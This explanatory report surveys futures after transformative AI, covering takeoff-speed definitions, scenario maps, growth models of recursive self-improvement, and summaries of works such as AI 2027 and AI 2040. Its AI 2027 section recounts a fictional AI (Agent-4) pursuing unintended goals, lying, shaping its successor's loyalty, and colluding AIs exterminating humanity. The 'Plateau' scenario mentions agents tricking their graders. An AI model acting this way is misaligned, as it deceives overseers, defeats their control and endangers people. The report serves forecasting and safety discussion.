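# Long-run futures after transformative AI: gradual continuation, hard takeoff and transcendence

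## The range of futures and the words used for them

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. People who expect it within their lifetimes disagree about what would follow. Some think history would continue in recognisable form, with better tools. Others think biological humanity would become a minor part of the world or leave it.

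Two pictures of 2060 illustrate the gap between possible futures. In one, a finance minister reads out a budget that AI systems drafted, the opposition calls it reckless, and an election is due in the spring. Office work has changed beyond recognition. A flat near the middle of a big city costs more than ever, because AI has made people richer but the amount of land there hasn't grown.

In the other scenario for 2060, most minds run on computers. Some began as people whose brains were scanned. Many are copies of copies, and they do a decade of research in a month of outside time. Elections may still exist in some places, but it is unclear how many votes a person who exists as four hundred copies should have.

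The 2060 with the budget is an example of gradual continuation, in which AI changes much but politics, institutions and scarcity persist, without a break in history. The 2060 of computer minds is an example of transcendence, in which minds leave biological life or the familiar world behind. This could happen through uploading, or through contact with other realities, such as that of whoever runs our universe if it is a simulation. Uploading relies on emulation, in which a computer program reproduces the workings of a particular brain. An emulated person is also called an upload.

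Serious forecasters disagree widely about how much the world will change in the coming decades. Ajeya Cotra, who works on forecasting AI risk, told 80,000 Hours (2026), in *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan*, that many people expect the next 25 or 50 years to go much like the last. Cotra thinks there is a pretty good chance that the world of 2050 will be as different from today's as today's is from the hunter-gatherers'.

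### How capable, and at what

The term "transformative AI" goes back to Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, who wanted a test based on consequences. The rough version compares AI's effect with that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. A longer version gives three ways to qualify:

- AI could do everything human scientists do in developing some technology that then remakes civilisation.
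- AI could do, at roughly human cost, the work that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages in 2016.
- A technology built on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could drive a transition of that size by itself.

So a system could be transformative and still hopeless at most of what people do, provided it was good enough at (say) designing experiments.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to AI with the ability to do about everything a human mind can do, but people use the term for quite different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions from the forecasting literature and from industry. It also cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which the median date was 2047 for machines that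 outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. AI has advanced so quickly since then that neither date is of much use now, but the 69-year gap between two milestones that sound so alike shows how much wording can affect a forecast.

Cotra tries to avoid the term "AGI" altogether. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, Cotra argued that people keep watering the term down, and proposed a self-sufficient AI population as a milestone that is harder to dilute. If every human died, these AIs and their robots could keep the power on, make new chips and go on copying themselves indefinitely. Cotra thought this milestone more likely than not within ten years, and guessed that many people who say AGI has already arrived would find that view crazy.

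Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans, or than large human organisations, at nearly all mental work. An AI that outdoes the best living chemist may still be far from outdoing a chemical company with ten thousand staff, so a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive can shift by years depending on whether the forecaster is comparing AI with individuals or organisations.

### What "slow" and "fast" mean

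Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. People who expect a short takeoff usually point to recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Forecasters often measure the inputs to this process as effective compute, or computing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. For example, tripling computing power and making algorithms four times as efficient gives twelve times the effective compute.

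In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely and did not rule out a slow one. In the rest of this report, a "hard takeoff" is one that lasts from days to about a year, which is too fast for institutions to respond in the usual way. This range covers the upper end of Bostrom's "fast" and part of "moderate".

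Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a different, economic test in 2018. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, which is closer to the usual rate, doubling takes about 23 years. Christiano's "slow" takeoff is thus faster than any recorded growth in world output, and far less gradual than the spread of electricity.

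The test is essentially whether growth speeds up in steps or in one jump, and it can be applied to the past. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found two apparent cases. One was between 4,000 and 3,000 BC. The other, less certain because records are sparse, was between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. Nothing since 3,000 BC qualifies, so the Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense.

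Cotra has suggested a third yardstick, progress in physical technology. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields like batteries, materials and robotics. The yardstick is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. On the fast view that Cotra describes in Planned Obsolescence, AI first improves itself for some months while the physical world hardly changes, and then produces centuries' worth of technology in days, weeks or months. On the slow view, the feedback loop also needs robots, chip factories and power plants, so it builds up gradually and outsiders can see it coming, but it still leads to an unrecognisable world within years. Cotra suspects that many sceptics expect no takeoff at all. They think automated research would speed up progress modestly or merely stop it from slowing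 down.

"Slow" is also confusing because it often means "smooth", as the LessWrong writer Raemon complains in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. If progress is smooth, AI helps build better AI all along, so the process may well finish earlier than one in which that help arrives only near the end. Raemon prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard". The last pair is a little awkward, since Raemon's "hard" describes the shape of the curve, while hard takeoff as defined above refers to duration.

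Writers can agree on every event in a history and still label it differently. Suppose world output doubles from the start of 2031 to the end of 2034, as ordinary AI spreads. In January 2035 a laboratory builds human-level AI. By September it has superintelligence, and during 2036 world output doubles again. Christiano would call this a slow takeoff, because the four-year doubling came before the one-year doubling. Bostrom would call it moderate, because the step from human-level AI to superintelligence took eight months. It is also a hard takeoff.

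A forecast of takeoff speed means little without its start and end points. Cotra notes that the people who expect AGI soonest tend to have a mild version of it in mind, so they start measuring takeoff earlier and it looks longer than it would under other people's definitions.

The distinction matters in practice. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a gradual takeoff would give people many chances to affect the outcome but no single place from which to control it, much as in ordinary politics. A sudden takeoff would come with little warning, so people would need to work out the theory of how to make AI safe beforehand, without trial and error.

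Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use across firms, governments and households, and it is distinct from all of these measures. Sarma and colleagues therefore treat takeoff and diffusion as separate disputes. AI could improve enormously inside a laboratory while the economy outside barely changed, and they point out that outsiders would then know very little about what was happening.

### Two maps of the possibilities

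Some writers lay out the whole range of futures instead of arguing for one. *Possible Futures* (Borretti, 2026) uses a decision tree with six questions and ten outcomes. The biggest question is whether we reach superintelligence.

If we don't, the outcome depends on whether lesser AI automates nearly all jobs anyway. If it doesn't, the result is "Enduring Complementarity", which Borretti calls the mundane future. AI stays brilliant at some things and poor at others, people move into management and work that depends on relationships, labour loses some bargaining power, and most people are fine. If it does, the result is a "Permanent Underclass", in which all income comes from owning capital or from welfare, and a person's place in life depends on what they owned when the jobs disappeared.

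If we reach superintelligence, the tree splits on alignment, which is whether the AI's makers can instil their own values in it. The unaligned branch then splits on "takeoff severity", by which Borretti means how deadly the AI is, rather than how fast takeoff happens. The deadly case is "Classic Doom". In the survivable case, the AI mostly leaves us alone and goes to another star. Borretti calls this "Orion's Arm", after a science-fiction setting in which humans and superintelligences coexist by occupying different volumes of space.

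An aligned AI may follow its operator's intent or an impersonal system of values. If it follows its operator's intent, the outcome depends on how many such AIs there are. One leads to "The World State", a few lead to "Power Concentration", and many lead to "MAD World". If it follows an impersonal system of values, it suppresses all rivals and becomes "The Singleton". Two other outcomes can follow directly from the present. One is catastrophe through misuse of AI. The other is the "Butlerian Jihad", whose milder form is an international agreement to stop building superintelligence.

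In general usage, a singleton is any single decision-maker, human or AI, that no rival can challenge, so the operator who rules Borretti's World State would count as one. Singletons matter to long-run forecasts mainly because they are an obvious route to lock-in, where values or power arrangements become fixed for a very long time. Borretti doubts they would stay fixed, because stars will shine for at least 100 trillion years and an AI that keeps modifying itself over that time might drift from its original values. The standard reply is that a superintelligence would be clever enough to prevent this drift, but Borretti thinks that amounts to treating superintelligence as magic. I know of no evidence that could settle this disagreement.

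The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, from July 2025, is a tool for European policymakers and covers a much shorter period. Its five scenarios, each with two endings, range from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. They are arranged on two axes. The first is speed, with automated AI research bringing rapid growth towards fully autonomous, general-purpose agents at one end and progress levelling off into narrower systems at the other. The second is whether a single dominant actor controls advanced AI development or several compete.

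"Plateau" is the scenario nearest to gradual continuation. High-quality training data runs out, AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering their tasks, and investors lose confidence. In one ending, AI settles in by 2029 as a cheap and widely available tool. In the other, a late breakthrough reaches freely downloadable models, someone removes the safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows. The Centre says there is no business-as-usual scenario, because existing AI is enough to change work and culture.

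The story "Plateau" has progress stalling over the course of 2026, but those dates have not held up. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people nearly five hours. That was above the existing exponential trend, and models have kept improving since. A plateau could still come later, at a higher level of ability.

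Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) warn in *Advanced AI*, the document version of the same study, that the axes are not precisely defined and the placements are approximate. The speed axis also combines how fast AI improves with how far it gets, because its "gradual" end is a world where AI stops short of general ability. A world that reached superintelligence after sixty years of steady work would have no obvious place on it. None of the six questions in Borretti's tree is about speed. Neither map has an axis or a question for uploading.

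### Three separate questions

Proposed futures differ in how fast change comes, whether things like scarcity, property, elections and rival states survive it, and where it ends. These features can combine in more ways than the two sketches of 2060 suggest.

| Future | Speed | What persists | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual continuation | Decades | Scarcity, politics, most institutions | People living with capable AI |
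| Hard takeoff, familiar world | Months | Land prices, rival states, elections | Superintelligence working within human institutions |
| Slow uploading | A century or more | Property and law, for most of the way | Most minds are emulations |
| Hard takeoff, then transcendence | Months | Little or nothing | Minds leave biological life behind |

People tend to forget the two middle rows. A laboratory might go from human-level AI to superintelligence in six months, but land in central London would still be limited, and voters and foreign governments would still have views about who gets what. Conversely, brain emulation might arrive after a century of neuroscience, first for the dying and then for the old, with courts working out the inheritance law as they went. Most minds would end up on computers, even though no single year would look like a break in history.

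The questions are separate, but their answers affect one another. In an example from Planned Obsolescence, a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons technology. The leading country could then probably impose its will on everyone else, and speed would have decided which political arrangements survive. This is a reason to think speed affects persistence, but it depends on better AI leading quickly to better weapons, which someone who expects slow diffusion will deny.

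A description of an endpoint also needs a date. The 2060 with the budget could turn into the world of computer minds by 2200, so the two pictures conflict about 2060 but not necessarily about later dates. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, two well-known scenarios, differ sharply over the coming years, but that alone doesn't tell us how far apart they would be about the year 3000.

A default expectation is the future someone plans for unless given specific reasons to expect another. A person can have a default expectation on some questions and not on others. Someone choosing a pension might reasonably assume that people will still own property, have no firm view on how long a takeoff would last, and leave the question of uploading open.

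## Four futures written out in detail

Anyone who writes a future step by step has to commit to what happens next, and few such stories get near the year 3000. Most of the well-known ones about AI stop by about 2040.

The four futures also serve different purposes. A forecast has partly failed if its dates are wrong. A recommendation hasn't failed in that way if nobody follows it, though it may still be wrong about what would have happened if people had. An illustration only has to be plausible and consistent.

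### Supervising the machines

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe the slowest of these futures in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to have very large effects, but spread over decades, mainly because organisations are slow to change how they work.

Part II of the essay describes a world without superintelligence at some undated point in this process, when AI is far more advanced than it was in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent because they think AI should be compared with people who have AI tools of their own, and they don't expect it to be meaningfully more capable than those people.

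Most people still have jobs, but the work has changed. A growing share of it is AI control, which means checking, monitoring and correcting AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor expect mental work to change the way manual work did. Before the Industrial Revolution most jobs consisted of manual labour, whereas factory workers today watch over automated lines, program robots, check quality, deal with breakdowns and do the few tasks machines can't yet manage. People also spend more time on specification, or spelling out exactly what they want an AI to do. Specification already takes much of the effort in outsourced software projects.

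They borrow an example from Karen Levy's work on truck drivers. Besides driving, truckers keep food at the right temperature, secure loads, inspect the vehicle twice a day, make repairs, handle paperwork and sometimes wait hours for a loading bay. AI may take over motorway driving fairly early, but many of the other tasks are harder to automate and would come much later.

In this world people and organisations hold the power. Firms audit systems before using them, and monitoring software alerts a person when something looks odd. Circuit breakers halt any system that crosses a safety threshold, and simple, reliable AIs monitor more capable ones. People don't approve each decision, because that would either lose most of the benefit of automation or turn into rubber-stamping. Firms are constantly tempted to let AI run bigger jobs from end to end, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect the cost of errors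 to restrain them, with some help from regulators. Their analysis leaves out military AI, a large omission in an account of who controls AI, because so much of it is classified.

They make some testable predictions. They expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

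Narayanan and Kapoor offer all this as their median outcome, without attaching probabilities. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction". They say 2027 will look pretty much like 2025. When other forecasters press them to describe 2035 or 2045, they decline, saying that people and institutions could still choose radically different futures.

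They also do not say what follows the world of Part II, writing "We do not know". They argue that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about how to prepare for an industrial society, but that trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile. They therefore describe gradual continuation for as far ahead as they think anyone can see, and do not claim that it lasts.

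### Office workers with little to do

The blogger L Rudolf L is much more willing to name years and companies in *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (2025), a deliberately very specific illustration of how things might go if current trends in AI continue.

Software changes first. By 2026 the world produces more code in a week than it did in all of 2020. A few high-school students build a near-copy of Windows in a month because they want one extra feature. Hardly any programmers lose their jobs, though. Non-technical managers are scared of breaking things they don't understand, and technical managers don't want smaller teams, so companies stop hiring instead.

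In 2027 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, finishes a system that it believes is AGI. Its leaders present it to senior US officials, including President Trump, who don't really see why it is such a big deal. As far as they can tell, AI got extremely good at writing software some time ago, and this is just another model.

Anthropic then tries recursive self-improvement, and by 2028 it has AIs that are superhuman at coding, mathematics and AI research. No intelligence explosion follows, because the AIs still have to run expensive experiments and aren't much better than people at judging which research is worth pursuing. When a reader asked why progress seemed to slow around 2030, L Rudolf L replied that it doesn't. The AIs keep getting cleverer, but people stop noticing because by then hardly anything is held back by a lack of intelligence.

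Around 2030, a typical office worker in a rich country attends a team meeting, checks how the AIs are doing and signs off on any decisions that a law or contract requires a human to approve. This takes a few hours. Workers spend the rest of the day chatting and scrolling, and many feel quietly guilty about it.

Companies could get rid of most of these workers, but few do. Some that try discover that someone they sacked knew something essential, and they can't work out who. Online mobs target others. In a few cases a former employee starts an AI-powered revenge cult, and several assassinations follow. Since profits are rising anyway, most firms settle for leaving jobs unfilled when people retire. They also replace foreign contractors with AI, which causes no political trouble at home.

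The losses therefore fall mostly on outsiders. Young people in rich countries can't find a first job, and India and the Philippines lose much of their service exports. AI has made intellectual ability easy to come by, so it loses status to charm and conformity.

In the United States, a populist, anti-AI wing of the Democratic Party gains ground and campaigns for laws to keep humans "in the loop" in companies and government. Its cleverer supporters admit that the laws would amount to a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work) paid through pointless jobs, because the country can't yet afford a real one. Republicans call it a jobs programme for Democratic voters, and they win the presidency in 2028. The European Union passes a milder version of the laws. In China, AI checks almost every digital message for dissent, and the government sells the system to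 smaller autocracies, which become dependent on it. As other careers close, more Chinese people join the Communist Party.

Growth in 2031 and 2032 is about 5% a year in the United States, which is high for a rich country but far from explosive. A fiscal crisis is also looming because the fund that pays for state pensions is running out. Even so, employers face growing pressure to drop their human workers, because they are competing with firms that have none. Some AI-run companies move to places with looser rules and serve their customers from there.

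Robots take longer than software. OpenAI delivers about 15,000 household robots in 2029, each for the price of a cheap car, and by late 2031 it is shipping a million a year. Robot-making capacity roughly quadruples each year and should grow faster once robots build more of the robots, but shortages of energy and land slow this growth. Regulation causes much of the land shortage.

By the end of the story, robot industry on Mars is growing fast enough to cover the planet by 2055. After a power struggle, the Chinese Communist Party has promised that at least a billion Han Chinese people will always exist and be free to have children biologically. This promise would make little sense unless people had begun to wonder why a government needs a population.

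The AIs in the final pages do what people tell them, but nobody steers the overall result. Each instruction slightly raises or lowers someone's power, and over many rounds the arrangements that spread fastest come to dominate. Human wishes influence the outcome somewhat, and would influence it more if people still understood their world and its balance of power still depended on them. In a reply to readers, L Rudolf L saw plausible arguments for two quite different long-run outcomes: competition so fierce that nobody can value anything except growth, and permanent lock-in.

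### A takeoff that feels ordinary

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, thinks a much bigger change has already begun and that most people will find it manageable. He wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, June 2025) that "the takeoff has started". (A "singularity" commonly means a period of technological change too fast for anyone to see past.) His claim puts the start of takeoff earlier than the previous section's definition does. His reason is that researchers already use AI to speed up AI research, which the essay calls "a larval version of recursive self-improvement".

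The essay gives a rough timetable but doesn't tell a story. Agents that do real mental work arrive in 2025, systems that can produce new insights probably arrive in 2026, and robots that can do tasks in the real world may come in 2027. After that, several processes become self-reinforcing. People might have to make the first million humanoid robots by conventional methods, but if those robots can then mine, drive trucks and run factories, they can build more robots, chip plants and data centres. During the 2030s, intelligence and energy become extremely abundant.

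In Altman's future, everyday life is still recognisable. People love their families, play games and swim in lakes. Whole classes of jobs disappear, and the new ones that replace them may look fake to us, as ours would to a farmer of a thousand years ago. By 2035 there might be space colonies or fast connections between brains and computers, and Altman expects that some people will choose to "plug in" while many others live much as before. Even the merging of people with machines "happens slowly". Each new wonder soon becomes routine, because exponential progress looks vertical when people look ahead but flat when they look back.

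Altman says that the 2030s may not be wildly different in the most important ways, but will probably be wildly different in other very important ways. It is hard to imagine a decade that would prove this wrong. Altman also runs a company that benefits if the public is relaxed about rapid progress. Still, the essay makes a substantive claim that people can adapt to almost anything, and this could hold even if the technology moved much faster than in L Rudolf L's story. The essay ends by advising developers to solve alignment first, and then to make superintelligence cheap and keep it out of the hands of any one person, company or country.

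### Ten years' delay by treaty

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, doesn't expect the gentle version unless governments intervene. In July 2026, his forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, which describes "Plan A", in which the United States and China delay superintelligence by ten years. The group's launch post calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction", but that applies only to the decision to adopt it. The main text presents the effects shown after adoption as predictions.

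In their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that Plan A's authors give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Even with the plan in place, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing to Plan A, summarizes the scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the late 2020s, AI companies are close to automating their own research. The US government grows alarmed but won't slow down alone, because China would carry on. In 2029 the two countries make a deal that enforces a tie in the AI race, which suits China because it has much the same fears and is losing.

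Each side expects the other to cheat if it can, so the deal relies on controlling the chips. Only a few companies design or manufacture advanced AI chips, and inspectors can track every new one from the factory. Sales records and the size of data centres help them find about 98.5% of the chips that already exist, which all go to secure sites that both countries inspect. The planners assume the other side has hidden the remaining 1.5%, and they calculate that a secret project with so few chips would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion. The plan lasts about a decade partly for this reason and partly because treaties between rivals tend to break down eventually.

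Companies must also publish how they train their models, which lets dozens of firms around the world catch up with the leaders. If the deal collapses, the signatories destroy the data centres built since it began, so that the race doesn't restart with far more computing power and go even faster than before. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

For the first few years, the companies keep training more capable AIs, below a limit that both governments raise together. Progress is slower than in an intelligence explosion but still fast, with economic growth reaching about 85% a year by 2032–33, according to Rodriguez and Cox.

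AI soon becomes able to take most white-collar jobs, and the US government pays every citizen a dividend. The dividend rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. That is a 64-fold increase, while an economy that doubled every year would grow only fourfold in the same period. The dividend can grow faster than the economy because the government ties it to the production of computing power. The dollar figures are also adjusted for an extreme fall in prices, so $1.6 million is hard to compare with a salary today.

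In the mid-2030s the countries pause AI development at systems that match or beat the top human experts. These AIs are cheaper and faster than people, and their population doubles once or twice a year. The countries also use tradable permits for computing power to limit economic growth to one doubling a year, partly to keep the peace. In Astral Codex Ten's example, one country grows at 150% a year and another at 100%. After ten years the first would be about nine times as large relative to its rival as at the start, and could easily crush it. The fastest growth takes place in special zones that all sides monitor.

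Readers of the launch post noticed a footnote in which world output in the 2030s grows by "200x orders of magnitude", evidently a misprint for 200-fold. A 200-fold increase would mean between seven and eight doublings in ten years, or average growth of about 70% a year.

By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid work. Kokotajlo describes people as materially very comfortable, with plenty of new homes built by robots. Today's political factions have broken up, new ones have formed around issues that hardly anyone argues about now, and some ideologies have faded. Society changes more slowly than technology because people still think at their usual speed, even with AI advisers that think about a hundred times faster. Rodriguez and Cox call the social changes "bewildering and scary", but possibly good.

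Meanwhile a vast number of AIs work on alignment inside guarded data centres. The network connections are so slow that copying an AI out would take decades, and AIs from rival companies and countries watch everything each one does. If alignment turns out to be harder than expected, the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely.

In the story, the work succeeds. Around 2040, governments give aligned AIs the final say over nuclear weapons and similar sources of power. Presidents and party leaders still decide ordinary policy, but the AIs can refuse to help with a coup or an unprovoked nuclear strike. The AIs then start an intelligence explosion, which soon leads to superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten says this timing is only for the narrative, and that people should wait until 2100 if the AIs say they need that long.

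The scenario's epilogue discusses what kind of auction might decide who gets how many galaxies. *AI 2040* leaves this topic out of its main text in case it puts off policymakers in Washington. That precaution may not have been enough, because one early reader still complained that politicians neither know nor care what an acausal trade is (roughly, a bargain between parties who can't communicate).

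### A year of automated research

In *AI 2027*, the same group (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) had already described what it expects without such a deal. They said explicitly that this was a forecast, not a recommendation. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. They wrote one ending, then a more hopeful one that starts from roughly the same premises.

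The story opens in mid-2025 with AI assistants that can order a burrito but often get it wrong. More specialised agents are already changing how programmers work. Late that year a fictional company called OpenBrain, which is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, builds the world's largest data centres. The data centres let it train Agent-1 with 200 times as much computation as GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023.

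OpenBrain uses its AIs mainly to speed up its own research. China steals a copy of Agent-2 in early 2027. In March OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of an AI that writes code better than the best human programmers. By September Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of it at about fifty times human speed, so each copy does almost a year of thinking every week.

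Agent-4 has also acquired goals that its makers never intended. OpenBrain's researchers find signs that it plans to make its successor loyal to itself rather than to the company. Someone leaks this to the press in October, causing a public outcry. With China only a couple of months behind, a committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the two endings split at this point.

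In the "race" ending, the committee keeps Agent-4 running. It builds Agent-5, which is loyal to Agent-4 and vastly more intelligent than any human. Agent-5 is so useful and persuasive that officials trust it with more and more of the government and the armed forces. Robot factories spread across special economic zones in the United States and China. The American and Chinese AIs then negotiate a deal between themselves, disguised as a peace treaty. In 2030, when the AIs no longer need people, they kill nearly everyone with biological weapons and hunt down the survivors. Robots scan the brains of the dead and store the results. By 2035 the AIs' industry is spreading through the solar system.

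In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 and brings in outside researchers. Once they catch Agent-4 lying, the committee shuts it down. OpenBrain switches to AIs whose reasoning people can read. The US government keeps the country ahead by giving OpenBrain the computing power of its American competitors. The new AIs become superintelligent in 2028 and remain loyal to the committee. China's superintelligence is misaligned, so the Americans promise it resources in deep space in exchange for its cooperation.

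Great prosperity follows. The Chinese government falls in a bloodless coup, a world government forms under American influence, and people begin to settle the solar system. The committee has enough power to rule permanently and happens to use it fairly well.

The slowdown is short, and both endings include a hard takeoff, with only months between the first AIs that can do research by themselves and superintelligence. Even the hopeful ending is not very hopeful. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project writes that the race in the earlier forecast leads to "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power".

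Kokotajlo and colleagues have since clarified and changed their dates. In a November 2025 note, they said that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI when they published, but that their medians were somewhat later. A median can be later than the most likely year because AGI might arrive much later than expected but can't arrive much earlier. By July 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, according to Rodriguez and Cox. In the story, AI advances beyond that level before the end of 2027.

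### The stories side by side

*AI 2027* has two rows because its endings unfold at similar speeds but otherwise have little in common. None of the works lists what stays scarce, so the entries in that column are inferences from the plots.

| Scenario | Speed | Who holds power | What is scarce | Last state described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI as Normal Technology* (forecast and advice) | Decades | People and organisations | Human oversight and clear instructions | Advanced AI under human control, with no date and no account of what follows |
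| *A History of the Future* (illustration) | Superhuman research AIs by 2028, but no sudden break; robot capacity grows about fourfold a year in the early 2030s | The US and Chinese governments, though nobody steers the overall result | Energy, land, and jobs for the young | An automated economy spreading on Mars, with people at its margins |
| *AI 2040* (recommendation with predicted effects) | Up to one economic doubling a year; superintelligence delayed to 2040 | Governments that inspect one another; from 2040, aligned AIs have the final say over weapons | Permits for computing power, and paid work | Humans and superintelligences planning the settlement of other galaxies |
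| *AI 2027*, race ending (forecast) | Months | The AIs | Computing power, and time to check what the AIs want | Humanity extinct and AI industry spreading through the solar system by 2035 |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending (forecast) | Months, after a brief pause | A small committee and its AIs | AIs that people can trust, and a say in what the committee does | People settling the solar system from 2030 under a US-led world government |

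## When AI research on AI could run away

*AI 2027* and *A History of the Future* both describe AIs that are better than people at AI research, but superintelligence follows within months only in *AI 2027*. The two differ over how strong recursive self-improvement would be. Better AI speeds up research, but research also gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, so self-improvement can speed up or fade depending on which effect is stronger.

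### Good's argument

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher Toby Ord quotes this passage in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

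The first step is hard to fault, but "unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose the machine designs a successor that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, then 2.5%, with the gain halving each time. Every machine builds a better one, forever, yet none is even 22% better than the first. An explosion requires the gains to stay large, or to come faster and faster.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to Good, that there may be no explosion if ideas get harder to find or if something else the research needs runs short. A few generations of successful self-improvement wouldn't show that an explosion will follow, either. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, points out that a larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily make the next arrive sooner, and that checking each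 improvement may take more resources over time.

### The growth equation

Most attempts to make Good's argument precise start from one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is the AI's capability and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. The constant k sets the overall pace, and r is the strength of the feedback.

- If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed of progress. The percentage growth rate stays the same, which is ordinary exponential growth.
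- If r is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the speed. Capability keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year.
- If r is above 1, the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising, and the curve reaches infinity at a definite date.

Mathematicians call that last feature a singularity, a narrower meaning than the one in the title of Altman's essay. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real AI to reach infinity. The equation might still fit well for a while, before something stops the process.

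The value of r comes from the economics of ideas. The economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 that technology advances according to

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1 − β)

where L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each of them is.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. Two teams may work on the same idea or get in each other's way, so λ is normally at most 1. Doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.74 times as fast if λ is 0.8, but only about 1.23 times as fast if λ is 0.3.

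The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of A lowers its percentage growth rate by about 19% if β is 0.3 and by about 43% if β is 0.8.

Now suppose AIs do all the research, and let A stand for how efficiently they use computing power. If a better algorithm lets the same AI run on half the chips, the company can run twice as many copies. The number of researchers is then L = CA, where C is the amount of computing power. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

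dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

If the stock of chips doesn't change, δC^λ is a constant, and the equation reduces to the original one with r = 1 + λ − β. So r is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. Better software supplies more researchers but also uses up the easy ideas, and the loop speeds up if the extra researchers more than make up for the harder problems.

Suppose A starts at 1, k is 1, and time is measured in years. In the fast case, λ is 0.8 and β is 0.3, so r is 1.5. In the slow case, λ is 0.3 and β is 0.8, so r is 0.5.

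| r | Capability after t years | After 1 year | After 1.9 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 2.25 | 3.8 | 36 |
| 1 | e^t | 2.7 | 6.7 | About 22,000 |
| 1.5 | 1/(1 − t/2)² | 4 | 400 | Infinite since year 2 |

All three cases start growing at the same speed, and after a year an observer with noisy data might struggle to tell them apart. In the fast case, the first doubling takes seven months, the second takes five, the third takes three and a half, and infinitely many doublings fit into two years. In the slow case, the doublings take ten months, then fourteen, then twenty, and by the tenth year capability is growing at only about 17% a year.

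These examples hold the number of chips fixed, which makes it harder for the loop to sustain itself. If computing power kept growing by a constant percentage, even the slow case would settle into steady exponential growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, relies on a similar point. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total mental work done by AI grows more than 500 times as fast. Once AI does about as much research as people do, total research effort must start growing much faster, whether or not the software loop could sustain itself without more chips.

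### Why the length of each cycle matters

The growth equation treats feedback as continuous, but in practice improvement comes in steps. An AI has an idea, tests it, and perhaps trains a new model, which can start on the next idea only once it is trained. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time. It may be seconds for an AI that rewrites the software around itself, months for the main training of a new model, and decades for a new way of making chips.

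A finite number of finite gains never adds up to infinity, so capability can reach infinity by some date only if infinitely many cycles finish before then. The cycles must therefore shrink towards zero, and fast enough that their total time is finite. Cycles of a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on shrink towards zero, but together they would take forever.

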